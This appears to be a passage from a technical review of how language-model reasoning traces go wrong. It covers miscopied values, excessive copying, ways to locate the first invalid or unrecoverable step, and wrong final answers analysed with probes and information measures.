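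Much of the difficulty is therefore in noticing the error, which a model's uncertainty does not always reveal. On the last-letter task, Qwen3-8B's uncertainty was as low on wrong tokens as on right ones. Correction can also fail, even when the error's position is known. Llama-3-8B solved none of the multiplications, with or without the method.

Disabling the retrieval heads described in the previous section can cause copying errors. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) compared a model's replies with these heads disabled to its replies with the same number of other heads disabled. One prompt asked for an introduction to Chengdu Push Biotechnology Co., Ltd, at No.8 Wuke West Second Road. With its retrieval heads disabled, the model called the company "Chengdu" and gave the street as "Wuke Road". With other heads disabled, it reproduced the name and address correctly.

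This prompt was a single sentence, so a copying failure does not require a long input. Ma and Okazaki report lost names only when they disabled retrieval heads, but they give examples rather than counts. Other replies from models with these heads disabled broke a required format or contradicted their own reasoning, so the heads appear to do more than copy names. Llama-3.1-8B still worked with 40 retrieval heads disabled, but with more than 60 disabled, its score on mathematics problems fell below 0.1 out of 1. In a model that damaged, a lost name would be weak evidence of a specific copying failure.

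### Values that change in long traces and agent runs

In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) found related failures in much longer traces. They gave QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a list of numbers and asked for the positions of the two that add up to a target. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and the model failed completely at 1,000 numbers. Arithmetic errors were not the main cause, since 98% of the equations in the traces were correct.

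In one list, position 75 holds −22,651 and position 76 holds 27,401. The trace skips −22,651 and assigns 27,401 to position 75, which misaligns the positions after it. The number is copied correctly but given the wrong position. In another case, the trace correctly works out that it needs 31,753 but fails to find the number, which it had already written down at position 156, and reports it as missing. Wrong positions were the more common error in short lists, and missed numbers in long ones.

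Ding and colleagues also had GPT-5 inspect QwQ's wrong answers across their whole benchmark of programming problems, which the model must work through by hand. GPT-5 found retrieval failures in 71.1% of the wrong answers, a broad category that included both forgetting an earlier conclusion and misreading the input. It also found poor exploration of alternatives in 89.2%, so at least 60% had both problems. The 71.1% therefore doesn't measure how often QwQ miscopied the input or how often a retrieval failure was the first error.

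*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) contains a clearer example of a copying failure. It gave agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools, tasks involving emails, spreadsheets and databases. In one run, the model correctly identified the vibration of machine M006 as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46, so the error arose between those two steps. Zeng and colleagues report that such distortions occur both in later reasoning and in code the model writes, and that long contexts make them worse. They use this case as an illustration and do not measure how often such errors happen.

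A program can pass values from one step to the next without the model retyping them. Zeng and colleagues tested a setup in which the model writes code that calls the tools, processes their outputs and returns only the result. In tests with 128,000 tokens of information to explore, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3%. The code also kept long outputs out of the context and helped the model work through every page of results, so fewer miscopied values can explain at most part of the gain.

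### Copying too much

A trace can also copy accurately but far more than it needs. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, call this repetitive copying. They measure it by sliding a window of n tokens along the trace and checking whether each run of n tokens also occurs in the prompt. For a trace of m tokens:

overlap = (number of matching windows) / (m − n + 1)

The share of ten-token windows in a trace that match the source measures how much was copied, but it barely changes when a token is miscopied. If a trace consists of a copied passage of 1,000 tokens with one wrong token in the middle, only 10 of its 991 windows fail to match, so the overlap is still 99%.

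Fang and colleagues tested seven models on arithmetic problems whose figures were scattered through long numerical text. Overlap between the prompt and the reasoning trace rose in every model as the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Measured with three-token windows, it rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least. Some of the rise may be due to chance, because a longer prompt contains more short phrases that a trace can match. Ten-token matches are better evidence of deliberate copying, and they reached 52.7% for Qwen3.5-9B at 64,000 tokens.

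Traces with heavy copying were usually wrong. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of problems correctly when its ten-token overlap was below 0.4. Above that level, accuracy dropped to 11% and then to zero, while the average trace grew from about 21,000 to more than 58,000 tokens. The pattern held among problems with similar numbers of reasoning steps, so difficulty alone does not explain it. Some of these failures occurred because the traces were cut off; in two of the Qwen models, most traces with very high overlap ran out of tokens before they finished.

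Fang and colleagues divided each model's ten-token overlap with the evidence by its overlap with the distractor text. This ratio was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in DeepSeek-V3.2 and in five of the six other models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little that the ratio was not very informative. These comparisons do not establish the direction of cause, since a model that can't find the evidence may copy more because it is still searching.

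The researchers then trained three Qwen3.5 models with a reward that depended on what they copied:

reward = A + 0.1 × (overlap with evidence) − 0.3 × (overlap with distractor text)

Here A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the overlaps use three-token windows. On inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 78.5 points across four benchmarks after training on correctness alone. Adding only the reward for evidence overlap lowered the average to 73.4, and adding only the penalty for distractor overlap lowered it to 72.0. Adding both raised it to 81.3.

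Trace length helps explain why rewarding evidence overlap alone did harm. On one benchmark, the reward raised a larger Qwen model's overlap only slightly, from 35.7% to 36.6%, but lengthened its average trace from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, so the amount of copied text roughly doubled. Fang and colleagues attribute this to copying from all parts of the input, which the reward did not discourage. With the penalty included, overlap fell to 27.0% and the average trace to 2,066 tokens.

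### Testing a copied value

An exact comparison can detect a miscopied value. The tester lists each value the trace takes from elsewhere and what that value describes, then compares the value with its source. Differences of format don't count, so 52000 matches 52,000. If a value recurs, the tester compares each later mention with both the input and the earlier step. For example, the vibration value for machine M006 passes at its first mention but fails later, when the model records it as 2.46.

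The comparison has to include each number's label. A search for the bare number would accept 27,401 at position 75, because that number occurs in the list. It would also accept 48,000 as the current price. In a 400-page file, even a miscopied number may match an unrelated one by chance. A paraphrase that drops a condition also passes the test, because its figures are correct. Rounding and unit changes, on the other hand, cause mismatches where nothing is wrong. The tester also needs to know which passage is the right source. Even a real copying error may not have affected the answer, and a mismatch does not show that it did.

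To test whether the error mattered, the tester cuts the trace off at the wrong value, inserts the right one and samples several continuations. Continuations from the uncorrected text serve as a control, since the model may correct the mistake without help. If 17 of 20 corrected continuations reach the correct balance of 29,500, compared with 2 of 20 uncorrected ones, the miscopied value accounts for most of the failures from that point.

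The copying error may have come first even if the corrected continuations still fail, because the model may make a separate mistake later or return to the amendment and miscopy it again. A successful correction doesn't show whether the error was in copying or selection, since replacing 48,000 with 52,000 repairs both. Distinguishing them requires comparing the copied passage with the source.

Li and colleagues came close to this test, but they corrected errors at known positions by switching off attention heads instead of inserting the right value. If an answer stayed wrong, the model may have made another mistake later, or switching off the heads may have failed to restore the right token.

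## The first invalid reasoning step, its origin and the loss of recovery

A model can find the right passages, copy every figure correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. To locate such an error, researchers look for the "first wrong step" of the trace, but they use the phrase for several different things:

- The first invalid step is the earliest one that does not follow from what precedes it.
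- The error origin is the step that introduces the mistake behind the wrong answer.
- The error exposure is the step at which that mistake first becomes visible to a checker.
- The unrecoverable step is the first one from which new continuations almost never reach the correct answer.

### Four candidates in one trace

All four can occur at different steps. The third column of this trace about the contract file gives an invented probability that a new continuation from that point would end in the correct balance.

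| Step | Text of the trace | Chance of a correct ending | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parties signed the contract in May. | 0.80 | First invalid step (the file says March) |
| 2 | The current price is 48,000. | 0.50 | Error origin |
| 3 | The payments come to 22,500. | 0.50 | Valid |
| 4 | The balance is 48,000 − 22,500 = 25,500. | 0.30 | Follows from steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | The price is settled, so the later pages need no check. | 0.05 | Unrecoverable step |
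| 6 | The 52,000 in the amendment must be for a separate job. | 0.00 | Error exposure |

No later step uses the date, so the mistake in step 1 does not affect the balance. After step 2 the model could still find the amendment and correct the price, but step 5 makes that very unlikely. A checker that has seen only the original clause accepts step 2 and has no reason to object until step 6, which contradicts the amendment. A checker that has seen the amendment would object at step 2, so where the error is exposed depends on the checker as well as on the trace.

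Someone correcting the trace needs to find step 2, while someone who wants to stop hopeless runs early needs to find step 5.

An invalid step can also do no lasting harm because the model corrects it:

1. The price is 52,000.
2. The payments come to 23,500.
3. The balance is 52,000 − 23,500 = 28,500.
4. Adding the payments back gives 28,500 + 13,000 + 9,500 = 51,000, which is not 52,000.
5. The payments come to 22,500, so the balance is 29,500.

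The error originates in step 2 and becomes visible in step 4. The trace recovered, so it has no unrecoverable step. A label for the first invalid step marks step 2 as wrong, while the whole-answer label marks the output as right.

### Checking a step against its neighbours

A common way to check a trace is to read it forwards and ask whether each step follows from the question and the steps already accepted. If the checker accepts a mistake, it will also accept later steps that build on the mistake, because the mistake is now one of their premises. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, add a check in the other direction. They define two values for each step bᵢ, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

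- Incoming support, Iᵢ: do the question and the accepted earlier steps support bᵢ?
- Outgoing compatibility, Oᵢ: is bᵢ a valid basis for the next step, bᵢ₊₁?

A step belongs to the mismatch set if it passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one. For a trace of n steps:

M = {i < n : Iᵢ = 1 and Oᵢ = 0}

A forward checker stops at the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0, which Wang and colleagues call τ_seq. The earliest exposure, τ_exp, is the smallest i that either has Iᵢ = 0 or belongs to M. Each is infinite if no step qualifies.

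Two short traces about the contract file show the difference. They have the same second step, and the forward checker has found the original price clause but overlooked how the amendment affects it.

| | Old-price trace | New-price trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The current price is 48,000. | The current price is 52,000. |
| Step 2 | The customer owes 52,000 − 22,500 = 29,500. | The customer owes 52,000 − 22,500 = 29,500. |
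| Incoming support, I₁ and I₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Outgoing compatibility, O₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Forward rejection, τ_seq | none | none |
| Earliest exposure, τ_exp | step 1 | none |

The file itself supports the second step in both traces. But a price of 48,000 doesn't justify subtracting from 52,000, so the old-price trace has a mismatch at step 1.

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems. First, the earliest exposure never comes after the forward rejection and sometimes comes before it, because τ_exp is the minimum of a set that contains every step the forward checker would reject, plus the mismatches. Second, checks of incoming support alone cannot always find the earliest exposure. The proof uses a pair of traces like the two above, with identical incoming values, so any rule based only on those values must give the same result for both. One trace has an exposure at step 1 and the other has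 none, so the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

The proofs are sound, but they depend heavily on how the paper defines exposure. A failed outgoing check counts as an exposure by definition, so a method without that check can miss one. The theorems don't establish that a forward checker must miss the origin, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exposure does not locate the source of the error.

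If a forward checker made no mistakes, the first step it rejected would be the first invalid step by definition. In the old-price trace, it would reject step 1 because the amendment overrides the clause. An outgoing check could then only add false alarms. For example, "The price is 52,000" and "The payments are 13,000 and 9,500" both follow from the file, but the price is not a basis for the payments, so the definition, read literally, gives O₁ = 0 even though nothing is wrong. The outgoing check can therefore help only by making up for the mistakes of real forward checkers, and only experiments can show whether it does.

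### Does looking ahead find the origin?

Wang and colleagues' method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), uses a language model for both checks. Where the checks disagree, PRO splits the step and its successor into smaller pieces and checks again, which can remove false alarms. To find the origin, the model reads the whole trace and proposes candidate steps. PRO keeps up to five, including the one where the problem became visible. It rewrites each candidate, checks whether the new version fits the surrounding steps, and uses the results to choose one as the origin.

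The test of PRO used 400 solutions to school-level word problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first wrong step. The table compares PRO with a single reading of the whole solution and with GoV, a forward-only method. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of flawed solutions for which the method correctly identified the first wrong step, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

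| Model used as checker | Whole solution at once | Forward checks (GoV) | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 / 98.4 | 68.1 / 94.8 | 68.1 / 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7 / 93.3 | 71.0 / 97.4 | 76.8 / 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7 / 79.3 | 79.7 / 95.3 | 80.7 / 95.3 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 68.6 / 94.3 | 68.6 / 93.3 | 70.5 / 92.7 |

PRO's advantage over forward checks is small. The percentages are consistent with 207 flawed and 193 correct solutions, so with Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 12 more errors than GoV but also rejected 13 more correct solutions. With the other three models, it located at most four more errors than GoV.

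The difference was larger on 450 medical traces, half of which contained an artificially inserted error. PRO located 27% to 42% of the errors, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 34% for GoV. It also rejected more of the correct traces than GoV did with every model. On sums over triangles of numbers, PRO scored one point below GoV at the smallest size and ten points above it at the largest (56.5% against 46.6%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that in longer traces, errors propagate further before they show. That is plausible, but they do not report how far the errors propagated.

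An ablation on ProcessBench suggests that the step where an error is exposed is a poor guide to its origin. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 68.1% of errors. Without the final comparison of candidates, it located only 44.9%, fewer than the 56.3% located by a version that also lacked the outgoing check and the splitting of steps. The outgoing check helped when the comparison was in place, since removing it lowered the result to 58.9%.

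One medical trace illustrates both the idea and a difficulty with it. The question asks what damaged the insulin-producing cells of a 10-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. According to the label, the error is in step 2, where the trace makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible statements about genes and immune cells, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, while furosemide is a diuretic. GoV located the error in step 5 and PRO located it in step 2. However, the unsupported claim in step 2 doesn't explain why step 5 mentions a diuretic, so step 5 may contain a separate error. If so, GoV missed the earlier error, but the one it found did not result from it.

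### When the trace can no longer recover

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define the point of failure by the model's remaining chance of success instead of the validity of its steps. The continuation value, V_t, is the probability that a continuation sampled after step t ends in a correct answer. V₀ is the value before any reasoning. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at the current step or any later step of the same trace:

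V*_t = max of V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

The unrecoverable step, which they call the PIT step, is the first step t at which V*_t ≤ 0.1. Taking the maximum over later steps keeps a temporary drop from counting as the loss of recovery, as in this invented example:

| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_t | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| V*_t | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

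The model seems unable to recover after step 2, but step 3 brings its chance of success back to 0.40. Step 4 is the unrecoverable step. An observer at step 2 could not have known this, because V*₂ depends on what the model wrote next.

The definition sorts wrong traces into three types:

- In a capability gap, V*₀ is already at or below 0.1. The model almost never reaches the answer, even when it starts again from the question, so no single step caused the failure.
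- In a PIT, the trace starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at some step.
- In a near miss, V*_t stays above 0.1 to the end, although this particular trace ended in a wrong answer.

If a model derives a balance of 29,500 in its trace but then reports 22,500, the error would usually be a near miss, because another reply sampled after the same trace would probably be correct.

Subhnil and colleagues classified 28,699 wrong traces from Qwen3-4B and 24,871 from Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems, estimating V_t by re-running the models from about 60% of the steps. Capability gaps made up 56% of the wrong traces for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. Their counts imply that PITs made up 39% and 38%, and near misses 5% and 9%. More than half of the wrong traces therefore had no step at which the model lost an answer it could previously have reached. However, each continuation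 was limited to 4,096 tokens, compared with about 16,000 for each original trace, so some apparent capability gaps may be problems that the model could solve with more tokens.

In the PITs, the unrecoverable step came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The best reachable value was usually already low just before that step, so in many traces the step completed a decline instead of causing a sudden loss. An earlier method, which selects the first step with the lowest estimated V_t, chose the same step in only 15% of the smaller model's PITs and 13% of the larger model's.

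A checker that correctly identifies whether each step follows from the earlier ones may still not find the unrecoverable step. Sometimes an invalid step is also the unrecoverable one. Subhnil and colleagues give the example of a sound solution in which a sign error leads into a wrong branch that the model never leaves. But the model usually corrects some invalid steps, like the wrong total in the five-step trace above. The trace may then become unrecoverable at a later step, or not at all.

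A model can also lose its chance of success without making an invalid step. It might make a correct substitution that turns an equation into one it can't solve, and the checker would accept every step. Whether a prefix is recoverable also depends on the model that continues it, whereas the validity of the steps does not. A stronger model may succeed from the same prefix. These results come from mathematics problems with short questions. A model that answers from a long file may have another way to recover, because it can reread the evidence.

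### Finding the error by reading the text

The most direct way to find the first invalid step is to have a person or a model read the trace. Two benchmarks from 2025 test how well models do this. According to Subhnil and colleagues, ProcessBench labels the first locally invalid step, and DeltaBench labels every erroneous section of a long trace. The earliest of DeltaBench's labelled sections gives a first error. These first-error labels approximate the origin better than the unrecoverable step, but the first invalid step may be a harmless slip, like the wrong date in the contract trace.

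The ProcessBench results above show how a model can do well at finding errors by rejecting too many solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2, reading each solution in one pass, located the error at the exact step in 81% of the flawed solutions, but it also reported errors in 21% of the correct ones.

A model can also look for the first error in its own trace. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. In one version, the model wrote its reasoning as separate thoughts, each a single observation, calculation or deduction, and later gave the number of the first wrong thought. In the other, it wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and quoted the wrong passage. The researchers told the models which of their answers were wrong.

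To score the replies, they asked three other models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, to find the first error independently. When the three disagreed, the earliest error any of them found became the reference. They call the text before the error named in a reply a clean prefix if it ends before the reference error. With separate thoughts, 60% to 80% of prefixes were clean, compared with 30% to 45% for continuous text.

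A prefix can be clean even when the model names a thought that is too early, so a model that always named its first thought would score 100%. The larger models' choices instead clustered around the reference thought. The smaller models more often named a thought that came too late.

The unit of measurement may account for part of the gap between the two versions. If the reference error is a miscalculation at the start of a 50-token thought, a model that flags the end of that thought still gives the right thought number. In continuous text, a quotation that starts 40 tokens after the reference error could count as late.

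The models reached the correct answer two to four times as often when they continued from a clean prefix as when they continued from one that still contained the reference error. Some of this difference may be due to easier problems, since a model that can find its error may also be better able to solve the problem.

The models did much worse when they had to judge for themselves which answers were wrong. A single check flagged 68% of the wrong answers but also 33% of the correct ones. After several rounds of locating errors and rewriting, the procedure had spoiled 10.9% of the answers that were correct at first and repaired only 6.2% of those that were wrong. A reliable whole-answer label is therefore useful even without the error's location, because it keeps the model from searching for errors in correct traces.

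In coding, *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo-3-7B to continue a failed attempt from just before the thought it had named as the first error. The paper then compared the thoughts the trained model named with those Claude Opus 4.5 named, in attempts that averaged about 17 thoughts. About half the time, the trained model named the same thought as Claude or an earlier one. When it did, at least one of four continuations from just before that thought succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the model named a later thought than Claude's.

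The figure of about one half is hard to interpret without a random baseline, because a randomly chosen thought would also sometimes fall at or before the reference thought, and more often when the reference thought comes late. Training from the named thoughts reached the same pass rate two to three times faster than training from random ones, which is indirect evidence that the choices were better than random.

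A checker can be much more accurate when it has the correct answer and a set of explicit rules. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) defines the first wrong step as the earliest one that verifiably contradicts the rules of its field. Its checker can label a step "verified", "violated" or "unresolved", so it doesn't have to guess when the rules don't cover a case. For the contract file, a rule that an amendment replaces the term it amends would let the checker mark "The current price is 48,000" as violated.

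They tested the checker on traces about faults in ventilation systems, respiratory diagnoses and insider-trading cases. It identified the exact step in 97% to 98% of the traces with a known first error and left 1% to 2% of all steps unresolved. These figures can't be compared with results for models that look for errors unaided. The traces had a fixed format, in which every step stated its evidence, the rule it applied and its conclusion. On the hardest cases with wrong conclusions, the checker's agreement with the reference labels for individual steps fell from 98–99% to 86–91%.

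### Disagreement and the size of a step

The reference labels in these studies are uncertain. The three models that Samanta and colleagues used for their study of separate thoughts agreed on the exact thought in 51% of cases, to within one thought in 74% and to within two in 85%. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because all three models could make the same mistake. Subhnil and colleagues cite earlier work showing that human annotators also disagree about which step is wrong.

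Some of this disagreement arises because even careful annotators can read an ambiguous statement differently. Suppose a trace reads "The contract price is 48,000" and then "The balance is 48,000 − 22,500 = 25,500". One annotator may mark the first sentence because it gives the wrong price. Another may read it as a true statement about the original contract and mark the subtraction, which treats that price as current. Both have found the same mistake, but they place it on different steps. A rule for ambiguous statements would settle such cases, although it would not make one reading more correct than the other.

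The size of a step affects both the label and its usefulness. If the two sentences above form a single step, the annotators agree, but the label no longer distinguishes a wrong price from a wrong calculation. Subhnil and colleagues used steps of at least 400 tokens and mostly tested every second one, so their unrecoverable step usually narrows the loss of recovery to a stretch of at least 800 tokens, and a single sign error could be anywhere in it.

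Shorter units give a more precise location but make disagreement more likely. On continuous text, the three reference models agreed in only 58% of cases, even when Samanta and colleagues allowed a difference of 10% of the solution's length. Exact-match scores are therefore hard to compare across studies. A miss by one step may be a single sentence in one study and 400 tokens in another, and if a trace has only one step, every method that detects an error also gets a perfect score for locating it. Reporting the distance in tokens as well as in steps would make results easier to compare.

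## Final-answer errors after correct reasoning

A reasoning trace with no invalid steps can still end in a wrong answer, as when the model derives the correct balance of 29,500 but reports the 22,500 already paid. Strictly defined, a final-answer error requires a trace that reached the right answer. Some researchers require only that the model's hidden states contain the right answer when it writes the wrong one. This wider definition also covers models that answer without a trace, but it overlaps with selection failures in which a model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it.

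A scorer can mark such a reply as wrong in three situations:

- The reply gives a wrong candidate, meaning another value of the right kind, such as 22,500.
- The reply gives no candidate, as in "The balance depends on the payment records".
- The reply gives the right value in a form that the scoring program can't read, such as "29.5k". The error then lies in the scoring.

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a sequence and reply with a single integer. Of 45,287 replies, 8.6% broke that format. More than half of these were blank, mostly because the model had reached its token limit. Others contained a usable answer. Given 55 items, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it would count them one by one, then gave 55. Given 110 items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote "110.110". A program that accepts only a bare integer would reject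 both replies.

Comparing the trace with the reply also requires the trace to reach one clear conclusion. *Beg to Differ* (2025), which labels mismatches between reasoning and answers, has a category for traces that end on several options, such as both A and D. *TRACE* (2026), which scores the argument in a trace, lists "wrong final selection" as one way a well-argued trace can accompany a wrong answer. It also lists false premises and misread questions, so a high reasoning score with a wrong answer does not establish a final-answer error.

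### Gate margin and value margin

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, separate wrong candidates from missing ones by using the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. One of their tasks assigns values to two keys, with filler text after each:

KEY1 = [apple] … KEY2 = [banana] … What is KEY1? KEY1 = [

Another task assigns three values in turn to the same key and asks for the first, so the model has to pass over the more recent ones. Every value is a single token from a list C of about 50 candidates, which puts guessing at about 2%. Let z(x) be the model's score for token x at the point where it must answer, and let V be the right value. The two margins are:

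gate margin = (highest z in C) − (highest z outside C)

value margin = z(V) − (highest z in C, leaving out V)

The model writes its highest-scoring token. A negative gate margin produces a gating error, in which the model writes something that isn't a candidate. A positive gate margin with a negative value margin produces a binding error, in which it writes the wrong candidate. The answer is right only if both margins are positive. In these invented cases, "apple" is correct and "banana" is its only serious rival:

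| Score of "apple" | Score of "banana" | Best score outside C | Gate margin | Value margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Right answer |
| 7.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Binding error |
| 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Gating error |
| 7.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Gating error |

Forcing the model to choose from the list would repair the third case but not the fourth, where the wrong candidate is also ahead.

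Karim and colleagues report that binding errors dominate when these tasks are hard, but this depends on the filler. For their main tests, they chose filler that repeats the wrong value 12 times to induce binding errors. They also tested filler made of one repeated token. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B at a distance of 256 tokens.

| Task | Filler | Accuracy | Gating errors, share of all errors | Binding errors, share of all errors |
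|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | Repeats the wrong value | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Two keys | One repeated token | 2.6% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| One key, three values | Repeats the wrong value | 4.3% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| One key, three values | One repeated token | 2.0% | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| One key, one value | Repeats the wrong value | 24.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

When the filler was a single repeated token, most errors were gating errors in 11 of the 12 conditions. In the last row of the table, the correct value outscored every other candidate in 90.7% of trials, but the model wrote it in only 24.0%.

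These models are small, with two to three billion parameters, and the tasks are synthetic, with at most a few thousand tokens of text. The tasks involve no reasoning trace, and the model only has to repeat the right value from the prompt, so the results concern the wider definition of a final-answer error. In the paper's one example of the strict kind, a model lists the letters of "strawberry" and keeps a correct running count of the r's, but its final answer changes from 3 to 6 and then to 8 as the trace gets longer.

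### A right value in the hidden state

To test whether the model still held the right value when it made a binding error, Karim and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the point of answering. In the two-key task, at a distance of 256 tokens, the probe recovered the right value in 74% of Qwen2.5-3B's binding errors, against about 2% by chance. At 512 tokens this fell to 39%. In the task with three values for one key, the probe recovered the right value in 35% of binding errors at 256 tokens and 12% at 512.

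Like the earlier probe results, this does not show that the model could use the value. After the last layer, only a fixed conversion from the hidden state to token scores remains, and it gave the wrong candidate a higher score. The probe is a different conversion, which the researchers fitted using the correct answers.

Dai and Fan found such a mismatch between readable and used information in six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probes could read the running count from the hidden state at the prompt's final token, but shifting that state along the probe's direction left the answer unchanged at almost every point they tested. Replacing the entire last-layer state with the one from another prompt did make the model output the first token of that prompt's answer. The answer therefore depended on the state, but not on the part the probe used to read the count.

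Activation patching tests for a causal effect. The researcher runs the model on a prompt where it succeeds and on one where it fails, copies one component's output from the successful run into the failing one, and measures how much of the right value's advantage this restores. Karim and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in their filler. Copying the output of a single late attention layer restored up to 18% of the advantage in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2b-it. Copying the output of the last feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, changed the advantage by −20%, +7% and −19%, respectively.

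They conclude that late attention layers restore the right value and late feed-forward blocks corrupt it. The figures support the claim about attention better than the one about feed-forward blocks. If the feed-forward output in the failing run had caused the error, replacing it with the output from the successful run should have helped, but in two of the three models the replacement pushed the scores further towards the wrong value.

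### Restating the evidence near the question

Karim and colleagues then repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. In the two-key task at 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. With three values for one key, it raised accuracy from zero to 76%.

The model can therefore answer in the required format when a copy of the value is nearby. Because the restatement supplies the value again, the test doesn't show that the hidden state already contained it, and the restatement would fix a selection failure just as well. The researchers defined two controls, restating something irrelevant and restating the wrong value, but they report results for neither.

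Restating the value did not help Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 2,048 tokens when one key had three values. Accuracy stayed at 0.3% or below. Karim and colleagues attribute this to gating errors. However, the average value margin was still negative (−1.35) after the restatement, so gating was probably not the only problem.

A more natural version of the task, based on notes, used two larger models. At 2,048 tokens, restating the evidence raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 43% to 60% and Gemma-2-9b-it's from 82% to 100%. With no filler, it raised Gemma's score from 33% to 100%. Restating evidence can therefore help even when there is no distance to overcome, so an improvement does not prove that distance caused the error.

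### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues describe the gap between hidden state and answer in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If H is the hidden state at the point of answering and Y is the highest-scoring candidate, then:

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

routing efficiency = used / available

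The model computes Y from H, so the used information can't exceed the available information. A low ratio of used to available information corresponds to the "know but don't tell" pattern described under evidence selection.

With 50 equally likely values, complete information is ln 50 = 3.91 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For an error rate ε among M equally likely candidates, Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the used information:

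I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

In the probe experiment at 256 tokens, Qwen's best candidate was right in 25.5% of trials, which gives a minimum of about 0.44 nats. Putting the probe's 74% into the same formula gives 2.32 nats.

The two figures suggest a gap but do not prove one. The 0.44 is only a minimum, so the answers may carry more information. The 2.32 comes from binding errors alone, so Karim and colleagues treat it as a rough indicator.

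Answers can also have high mutual information with the right values and still be wrong. Suppose a model always answers with the value that follows the right one on a fixed list. Every answer is wrong, but anyone who knows the pattern can work out the right value from the answer, so the "used" information is complete. The "available" information is similarly broad, because it includes information in forms that the model cannot turn into an answer.

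### A baseline without the evidence

A model may favour or avoid the right value even without seeing the evidence. To measure this, Karim and colleagues scrub the evidence, which means removing its content and keeping the layout, as in KEY1 = [REDACTED]. The probability p₀ that the model still gives the right value is the baseline. Sainath's control prompt, described earlier, serves a similar purpose. Here the baseline also sets the minimum amount of information needed to reach a success rate p:

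D(p‖p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

In the paper's example, a bias towards recent values leaves the right answer with a baseline of 0.05, and the target is 0.9:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.601 − 0.225 = 2.376 nats, or 3.43 bits

The paper gives about 2.25 nats and 3.2 bits, which is too low. (2.25 happens to be ln(0.95/0.1), the size of the second logarithm before weighting.)

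The baseline depends on how the tester removes the evidence. According to Karim and colleagues, a visible marker such as [REDACTED] usually makes the model's answers more hesitant, which lowers the baseline and raises the amount of evidence required. They therefore also test versions that delete the passage or replace it with a mask of the same length, and accept a result only if it holds for every version.

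They applied the idea to answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark that is closer to document questions than the key tasks are. A verifier estimates the probability that a claim is supported, p₁ with the evidence and p₀ without it. The claim passes if D(p₁‖p₀) is at least D(0.75‖p₀). About a fifth of the cases passed, and 83% of those had the right answer, compared with 62% of the flagged cases. A flag is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer. When p₁ and 0.75 are both above p₀, the test reduces to p₁ ≥ 0.75, because D(p‖p₀) grows as p rises above p₀, so the value of p₀ doesn't affect the result.

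### Traces that stay right while the answer changes

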